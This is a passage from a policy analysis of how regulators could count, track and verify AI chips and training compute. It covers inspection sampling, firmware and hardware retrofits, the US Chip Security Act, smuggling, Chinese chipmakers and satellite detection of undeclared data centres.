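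The coverage a census needs depends on the compute threshold. Missing 1% of the 2025 stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 200,000 unaccounted for, enough for 250 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year or 25 runs of 10^26. To rule out even one year-long run of 10^26 FLOP on unaccounted chips, a census would have to find all but 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 99.96% of the stock. For 10^25 FLOP, it would have to find 99.996%. These calculations assume that one group controls all the missing chips, which is unlikely if they are scattered among many owners. Still, a census that succeeds by ordinary statistical standards can leave a lot of compute outside the scheme.

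A registry keeps a census of existing chips up to date. Aarne and Petrie propose registering equipped chips, unequipped AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the equipment those factories use, and inspecting a random sample of each. For an unequipped chip, the inspector would check that the registered owner still controls it and that it isn't part of a powerful unregistered cluster. Factory inspections would keep manufacturers from secretly making more unequipped chips.

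They would also set a low threshold for registration. Registering a chip costs little, and if older chips later prove more dangerous than expected, the regulator will already know where they are.

### What random inspection can detect

The formula that Aarne and Petrie use for testing new chips at the factory also applies to random inspection of chips already sold. If *n* registered chips are missing and inspectors check a random fraction *p* of all registered chips, the chance that they select at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

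Suppose inspectors check one chip in a thousand each year. If 8,000 H100s have disappeared, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, the inspectors are almost certain to notice. If 800 have disappeared, enough for 10^25 FLOP, the chance that they notice is 55%. Checking one chip in 300 raises that chance to 93%.

Newer chips are harder to track by sampling because fewer of them do the same work. Nvidia's B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 320 of them can replace 800 H100s, and a sample of one in a thousand would catch the loss only 27% of the time. Inspectors can bring the chance back to 55% by sampling in proportion to computing power.

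The workload looks manageable. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 21 million chips of all kinds sold from 2022 to the autumn of 2025, so inspecting one in a thousand would mean checking about 21,000, most of them in large data centres. The formula assumes that inspectors can tell one chip from another and freely choose which to inspect. It does not cover chips that never entered the registry, which inspectors would have to find by searching for undeclared sites.

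Inspection also doesn't show what the chips have been used for. A registered cluster of 10,000 unequipped H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 FLOP in ten months without any chips leaving the building. The regulator therefore needs to either limit the size of unequipped clusters or find a way to measure how much computation they perform.

### Updating chips through firmware and software

Firmware updates are among the fastest ways to give an old chip some of the functions of one built with the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that disables existing accelerators unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews an authorisation. The regulator could make each renewal depend on evidence about how the owner has used the chip. CNAS suggests starting with chips for export to places where the risk of diversion is high.

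If a firmware update adds the mechanism to a chip after sale, the mechanism's security depends on features already in the chip. These include signature checks, which the H100 uses to block unsigned firmware, and rollback protection, which keeps the owner from reinstalling an older version. Neither fully withstands an attacker with physical access. Because accelerator designs are generally proprietary, outsiders would find it hard to check what the firmware does, and writing the update would probably require substantial help from the chip's designer.

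More basically, somebody has to install the update. A cloud company under the regulator's jurisdiction will do so if the law requires it. An owner who wants to keep an unrestricted chip can decline, and a chip that runs the old firmware offline sends no signal that would reveal it. Firmware updates can therefore add the mechanism to many of the chips that a census has already found, but to very few of the others.

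Signed software records are quicker still. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing an approach in which the processors that manage the accelerators sign a record of the code and data loaded for a training run. An auditor can compare the developer's logs with the signatures. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's supporting technology was in early release and worked on only one server at a time, which is far too small for a frontier run.

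Such a record can show what a developer ran, but it cannot stop the developer from running something else with different software. Petrie and Aarne think it may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They see it as a stopgap for use between states, to be combined with tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence work until better hardware is ready.

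### Adding hardware to existing servers

A regulator could also require owners to add a flexHEG's guarantee processor to servers they already have. Petrie and Aarne describe three places for it:

- **A spare expansion slot.** Trays in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized system, have eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. A processor in one of them might read the accelerator's memory directly. The current version of Nvidia's privacy protection blocks such access, so Nvidia might have to change it.
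- **The server's management module.** In many newer designs this is a plug-in card that owners can replace easily, and it already receives information such as power use. But it does not sit on the main path that data takes, which makes its readings easier to falsify.
- **The network card.** All traffic between an accelerator and the wider network passes through it, and Amazon already makes its own version for its NVL72 systems.

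The network card looks like the best choice for verifying large runs, because a developer cannot combine thousands of accelerators without sending data between servers. It would also suit countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips and so could not use a mechanism built into those chips.

Hardware added to an accelerator is easier to separate from it than a built-in circuit, so the two need a protective enclosure around them. The regulator also has to protect the parts between the factory and the data centre. Given these difficulties, Aarne and Petrie hope only that owners could return "some fraction" of the chips for refitting after a census.

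Refitting the chips already sold would be expensive, but not absurdly so. At the average prices Epoch AI uses, the chips in its sales table cost about $300 billion new. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 5% cost increase would be tolerable if regulations required it. For the chips alone, that allows about $15 billion to refit all of them. This averages around $700 per chip, but it would be about $1,850 for a B200 and only $200 for one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

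### Measuring the work from outside

Some verification needs no access to the chip's internals. A power meter on a server or rack records how heavily the chips are being used, and an owner cannot easily falsify the reading without altering the equipment. Petrie and Aarne think that patterns in power use could help identify the type of workload and reveal unusual activity.

Power readings do not show which model the operations went into. Measurements of traffic between accelerators help, because chips working on the same run have to exchange data. The two sources also check each other, since an owner who wants to mislead must falsify both consistently. As a further check, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras to watch for interference with a cluster. The cameras would be placed so that they reveal nothing about its computations.

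Outside measurement works with almost any accelerator, including models too old for a firmware update, but it is imprecise. A meter may show convincingly that a site was nearly idle or far too small for a 10^26 FLOP run. It is much less useful for determining whether a busy site stayed just below a threshold.

### Buying chips back and supervising their retirement

Destroying a chip is the only remedy that permanently removes it from the stock. A government that bought back every chip in Epoch AI's table at its original price would pay about $300 billion and shut down most of the AI industry. A selective buyback is more realistic. The table lists about a million Nvidia A100 and A800 chips sold in 2022 and 2023, which cost $12 billion new. They amount to 320,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 2% of the 2025 stock but enough for 400 training runs of 10^25 FLOP a year.

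Old chips are natural candidates for a regulator to buy because their commercial value falls faster than their ability to perform a fixed amount of computation. Data centre operators short of electricity will eventually want to replace them with chips that do more work per watt. A regulator that waits until then can pay far less than the original price, though the rising rental prices of 2026 show that the wait may be long.

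For flexHEG devices that fail, Aarne and Petrie propose verifiable disposal, for example at a trusted facility that destroys them. The case for verifiable disposal is at least as strong for chips without the mechanism, since someone can use a working one outside the scheme without tampering with it. The owner would surrender each chip at the end of its life, and the facility would check its identity and destroy it. The registry would remove the chip's entry only after its destruction.

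The facilities would be busiest several years after the largest sales. Customers bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If those chips last six years, they will wear out in 2031, and chips from the larger 2026 purchases will wear out in 2032.

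## Chips that no rule requires to be equipped

Chips bought before a requirement began will eventually go out of use, but factories keep making new chips that the requirement never covers. These include chips exempt by law, smuggled chips, chips from makers outside the law's reach, and graphics cards sold for gaming.

### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The US Chip Security Act shows how much a real mandate can leave out. Its purpose is to stop smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee spoke of keeping AI chips from the Chinese military. The committee passed the act 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders later attached it to the annual defence bill. The bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson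 and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

In June, the Act's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, set out its terms in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed some of those terms by December.

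The June text defines covered chips by their export-control classification. It mainly covers the classes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. It excludes central processors, network switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centres.

The requirement applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The text doesn't direct the Commerce Department to apply it to chips in the United States, which is by far the largest exemption. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States. If that share held for the whole stock at the end of 2025, around 15 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were exempt, and every new American data centre adds to that number. American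 regulators can reach those chips through other laws, but a treaty partner such as China can't, and would see a scheme that exempts most of the world's AI compute.

Chips already abroad are mostly exempt as well. A chip in a Malaysian data centre when the rule takes effect needs no mechanism until somebody re-exports or transfers it. The Commerce Department may, however, verify where these chips are and who owns them, and may keep a record of each chip's location and user. That record would be the overseas part of the registry that Aarne and Petrie propose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

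### What counts as a mechanism

An earlier version of the bill, which the House China Select Committee published, defined a chip security mechanism in general terms as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The June text adds examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
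- location checks that measure how long the chip takes to answer a signal
- anything else that the Commerce Department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but the company signs them, whereas a chip signs a cryptographic attestation. To use this option, a company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of its chips, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably do for their foreign data centres. The owners of much of the covered compute might therefore comply by vouching for it themselves.

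Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. But the formula for the chance of noticing missing chips assumes that inspectors choose which chips to check and that the owner can't predict their choice.

None of the listed options counts FLOP. The Act also says it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or anything that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. An exporter could comply fully with the Act without installing any part of a flexHEG or an off-switch.

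### The deadlines

| Time after enactment | Step | Date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce Department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rule, with mechanisms required for exports | December 2027 |
| 2 years | First assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated yearly for three years | December 2028 |
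| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Commerce Department may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

The version introduced in May 2025 allowed 180 days for the basic requirement and obliged the department to adopt stronger mechanisms that it judged appropriate. Rehman compares this with the committee's March 2026 text, which extended the first deadline to a year and made the stronger mechanisms optional.

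The June amendment also loosened a reporting provision. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, but under the June version the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, an exporter could learn that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not have to tell anyone.

### Why a chip's location says little about its work

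The most technical of the listed options is the location check, often called ping-based location verification. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a message that proves its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

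Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is 400 kilometres. Any delay in the network or the chip makes the chip seem farther away than it is, so slow equipment causes false alarms but cannot make a distant chip seem close.

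Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to place a chip in a particular building, which a census for inspections would need.

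Even a perfectly accurate location doesn't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A cluster in the right data centre can pass every location check while carrying out a run far above the threshold, and its user may be renting the chips from another country. Congress is treating remote use as a separate problem. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

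Location checks help a regulator account for chips, but they don't help it measure a run. Transformer reports that the checks don't expose the data a chip is processing, which might make customers more willing to accept them.

### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

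Nvidia's own worry was mainly commercial. Foreign customers may buy from someone else if they think American chips send information to the US government. Chinese authorities had questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company answered that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. When Congress moved to add the legislation to the defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing also objected to the legislation.

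The objection that the method isn't feasible has weakened. By 2025, researchers had demonstrated it on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as the trusted landmarks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that customers have spent on the chips.

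In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that chip tracking is feasible. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account comes only from Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

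Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account easier to believe. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool against smuggling. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News, which puts the tool's coverage at about 100,000 chips. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 21 million chips in Epoch AI's sales table.

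The commercial objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns what customers believe rather than what the chips do. It is also stronger against a mechanism that meters training than against one that only reports a location. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

### Smuggled chips

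The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

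The most quoted figure for smuggling into China is more than 450,000 advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview with CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, gives it as "one estimate" without naming an author. Feldgoise says that researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the total from known cases, so the figure probably comes from one of those models. In 2025, CNAS researchers published an estimate for 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the two figures are comparable, smuggling roughly doubled in 2025.

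The range is wide because nobody can tell from the known cases how much smuggling remains hidden. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice the known one if half the smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known one if 90% is.

Even if every smuggled chip were only as fast as an H100, 450,000 of them could perform about 560 training runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each. They would add more than 40% to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies without counting smuggled chips. Many small owners probably hold the smuggled chips, but Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000 chips and go directly into data centres. The chips in one such shipment could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month.

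An off-switch would be more useful against smuggling than a mechanism that only reports, because a smuggled chip would stop working once its licensed allowance ran out.

### Comparing location checks with inspections

CSET's researchers compared five ways to find out where exported chips are: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

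They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. Feldgoise still calls the limitations of ping-based checks serious and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

It is not very surprising that CSET's ranking holds in all 10 million scenarios, because checking another chip costs almost nothing once the servers are running, whereas an inspector has to travel. The comparison also counts only diverted chips. An inspector in the building can see how many chips there are, how they are connected and whether a power meter is working, all of which matter for a limit on training runs. CSET's ranking is therefore not a good reason to leave inspectors out of a scheme that counts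 FLOP.

CSET expects location checks to produce leads and to make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

### Huawei and other Chinese makers

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. A 910C has about 0.8 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so the 2025 output would equal about 240,000 H100s, or about a sixth of the AI compute Chinese companies held at the end of that year, including smuggled chips. Counting Huawei's older chips would raise that share. The planned 2026 output would be enough for 600 training runs of 10^25 FLOP a year.

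Huawei's output of computing power may grow even as it falls further behind Nvidia's. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, projected in December 2025 that Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Nvidia's output is growing fast. If it grows 2.5 times a year, McGuire's percentages imply that Huawei's doubles in 2026 and grows by another quarter in 2027. Other Chinese makers, such as Cambricon, add to this supply, and Transformer mentions reported efforts to triple China's production of AI chips in 2026.

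An American mandate works through exports, so it doesn't bind these companies. When Huawei designs a chip in China, has it made there and sells it to a Chinese customer, there is no American exporter for the Commerce Department to impose a condition on. The MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would restrict sales of the equipment that Chinese factories use. That might reduce the number of chips made without the mechanism, but it would not put the mechanism on any of them.

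Some of the same legislation also pushes Chinese buyers towards chips without the mechanism. The defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling its licensed H200s there. The more American chips the United States keeps out of China, the more of China's compute will come from makers the United States can't regulate. People who care mainly about China's total compute may accept this, but it would make what China trains harder to verify, because China would have fewer of the chips most likely to carry an American mechanism.

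The Chip Security Act's waiver lets the Commerce Department suspend the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if export-control powers have not dealt with enough of the foreign chips outside the rules. Growth in unequipped Chinese chips could therefore become a reason to stop equipping American ones.

Only China can require a mechanism in Huawei's chips, and it would presumably do so only under an agreement that also bound the United States. Each country could then add guarantee processors to its own accelerators through the network card. Until such an agreement exists, a verifier has to count all of Huawei's chips as unequipped.

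### Consumer graphics cards

The graphics card in a gaming computer does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI accelerator. Aarne and Petrie would still exempt consumer chips, which they regard as a marginal source of compute.

Gaming cards are poorly suited to large training runs. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card from 2022 to early 2025, performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a sixth of an H100's speed. If RTX 4090s achieved the same utilisation as H100s, about 4,800 of them could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, but they would almost certainly achieve much less. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 terabytes. That would fill 81 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, or 270 RTX 4090s, which have 24. The cards must also exchange data constantly, and an H100's links to its neighbours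 carry about 14 times as much data per second as an RTX 4090's connection to the rest of its computer.

Although there are many of these cards, they are marginal because they are scattered. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counted about 35 million graphics cards for desktop computers shipped in 2024. Most are far slower than an RTX 4090. If the average card has 5% of an H100's computing power, which is only a guess, a year's shipments come to 1.75 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies owned in total at the end of 2025. Shipments have not grown nearly as fast as those of AI chips, so the share of the world's compute in gaming computers is falling.

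Requiring a mechanism in every graphics card would place tens of millions of households under a scheme meant for a few thousand data centres. It would add little information, because nearly all the reports would come from cards used for playing games. Exempting these cards is sensible as long as they stay in those households.

The Chip Security Act covers only chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. Coverage therefore depends on how the manufacturer sells a card, regardless of what the buyer does with it. Five thousand gaming cards in a warehouse would be exempt, although together they might have the computing power of 800 H100s. Also basing coverage on how many cards one owner operates in one place would close this gap without regulating people's gaming computers.

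### Training over ordinary internet links

A more basic objection to exempting scattered chips is that a training run may not need its chips to be in one place. Decentralised training spreads a run over computers in different locations, connected over the public internet.

Ordinary training methods make this impractical. After every step, the chips combine the adjustments each has calculated for the model's parameters. For a model with 72 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, those adjustments take up 144 gigabytes. Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

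Researchers have found ways to train a model across groups of chips that communicate much less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. The original experiments reduced communication by a factor of 500, though on small models. Later work also compresses what the groups send.

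The largest published run of this kind in early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 38 H100-years. The European threshold is 21 times that amount. Grok-3, from a year earlier, took at least 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. This extrapolation is unreliable because it is based on a handful of runs that started from almost nothing, and the growth can continue only if someone supplies ever more chips.

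Decentralised runs are much closer to a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. If they kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass it in the spring of 2027, about a year after Covenant-72B. Even if growth slowed to fivefold a year, they would pass it in early 2028.

So far, these decentralised runs are weak evidence against exempting gaming cards in particular. The participants in Covenant-72B contributed servers full of data-centre chips, and INTELLECT-1, a decentralised run from 2024, used H100s. The organisers had good reason to prefer these chips, because each participant has to hold a copy of the model, which is far easier on one well-connected server than across dozens of gaming computers. The runs are a greater problem for rules that treat small clusters as harmless. Ten sites with 80 H100s each have the same computing power as one site with 800, and slow links between sites are becoming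 less of an obstacle to using that power for a single run.

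## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Signed reports, registry entries and location checks cover only chips that the regulator already knows about. To find a building full of chips it doesn't know about, a regulator needs evidence that doesn't come from the chips, such as cooling equipment visible from above, electricity records, sales records and reports from people who know about the site.

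### Why small sites are mainly a problem for detection

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips compliant
- bringing every newly made chip into a monitored facility
- detecting existing capacity that is hidden.

They ask whether each task gets harder as a violation takes less compute, and conclude that only detection breaks down.

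Monitoring still works when the compute threshold falls because inspectors, sensors and on-chip mechanisms check each chip individually. A lower threshold brings more facilities under the rules and costs more, but it doesn't make any one facility harder to monitor. If doubts about a facility remain, the authorities can cut its power.

New chips stay traceable because few companies make the essential parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If the compute threshold fell low enough, a secret factory making simpler chips might become practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres that matter at that threshold.

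Detection has no such fallback. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. There are also more buildings that resemble it.

This ranking of the tasks seems right, but it relies on optimistic assumptions about new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out their measures successfully, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's work. One search at the start of an agreement would be enough if every new chip reached a monitored facility, but the search has to continue as long as smugglers move chips in large numbers and Huawei's factories are outside any shared monitoring.

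Treaty designers have given detection less attention than monitoring. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the ones by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no measures for detecting hidden sites. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains many, but it would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 16 kW, and no method in the comparison comes close to detecting a site that small from outside.

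### What outsiders can see at each size

The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence. The last column assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Extensive plant around or on top of the building | Other very large data centres, cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry | Yes |
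| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Several hundred or more data centres, plus paper mills and smelters | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores | Unlikely by satellite |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinctive sign |

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data centre because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller buildings do. Since 10,000 H100-equivalents need a building of just 2,000 square metres, a row of towers next to it stands out.

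A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of central chillers as ordinary commercial buildings. About 3% of the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States in 2018 had them, or about 180,000 buildings. If software that scans satellite images wrongly flagged just 1% of those, inspectors would have to rule out 1,800 buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents can use the packaged air-conditioning units that sit on 43% of commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million.

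Electricity records can also provide a clue, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial customers use much less at night. A utility can easily see a 10 MW load but can't tell from its size what it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 of them with an average capacity of 75 MW. For data centres above 100 kW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges have similar loads.

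The two clues are more informative together than alone, because many buildings have chillers and many have steady loads, but fewer have both without an obvious reason. A satellite can photograph any country, but an aircraft needs access to the airspace, and electricity records require the utility's help. A regulator can therefore expect to combine these methods at home, but may have only satellite images of a rival state.

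### How firm the 10 MW limit is

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from one piece of work. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published software that identifies which buildings in satellite images are data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

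The sample has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also little evidence of how often it would fail on small sites. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection works at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest site that anyone could find.

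Sites above 10 MW can also lack the outdoor cooling fans that usually identify a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre catalogue notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

The detection limit is in megawatts, so the amount of compute that fits under it depends on the chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that ratio, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents. For Google's site in Nebraska, the figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* work out at about 8,400 per 10 MW today and about 23,000 by the third quarter of 2028, as newer chips arrive. Unless search methods improve, they will therefore miss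 more computing power every year. Designers who set a rule's detection limit at 10,000 H100-equivalents should plan to revise it.

Better sensors might lower the limit. The British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Images like this could help establish whether a known site is running. But the mine is one of the largest data centres in the United States, so the image is no evidence that the method can find a small one. Heat also doesn't reveal whether a building's computers are training AI or mining bitcoin.

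### What open researchers have located

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public test of how much an organised search can find. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an early version had located about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

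The researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news story or another database, then look for permits and satellite images of the site. Cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Local authorities regulate diesel generators because they pollute the air, so the permits often give their number and capacity.

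The researchers also use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI expects such an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Compute is harder to estimate because it also depends on which chips are inside. *AI data centers updates* records that in early December Epoch AI cut its figure for a site in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, from 123,000 to 108,000 H100-equivalents. An error of that size matters less to a regulator than knowing that the site exists.

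The rise from 15% to 46% suggests that the early figure mostly reflected how little anyone had searched. The remaining 54% is not really hidden either, since the catalogue is mainly American, gives priority to large sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also warns that many data centres below 100 MW are obscure and could together hold significant compute. Clymer's software did not begin to fail until sites were a tenth of that size, so finding the right photograph to examine is harder than recognising a data centre in it.

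These results come from owners who mostly didn't mind being found, though some lawful developers are secretive. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how companies plan sites through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. A regulator can't treat a shell company as evidence of a violation, because companies set up many of them in response to commercial rivalry and local politics.

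### How much compute has no known owner

Sales figures set a limit on how much compute a search could miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. The total matches the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total. The two units are easy to confuse because, by coincidence, about 21 million physical chips were sold from 2022 to the autumn of 2025. The difference matters to an inspector because a million H100-equivalents could be a million H100s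 or only 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing. The bound is very loose, because a million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about a gigawatt and rival the largest known data centre, which nobody could overlook. If the missing chips are in undeclared sites at all, they are probably spread over many smaller ones.

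However, a million could be too low as a limit on all hidden compute. That figure is Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of what further tracing would achieve, and the ownership data alone support only a figure of 4.5 million. The data also describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since then. If the same 5% of today's stock were unaccounted for, that would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

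Nobody has traced the 15.7 million H100-equivalents chip by chip, either. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing Nvidia's sales among customers, using Nvidia's revenue statements, analysts' estimates and each customer's capital spending. Nvidia said, for example, that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. This method is a reasonable way to estimate Microsoft's share, but it would not reveal a missing shipment of 10,000 chips. The estimates also don't show where the chips are, so even a well-known company could have an undeclared data centre.

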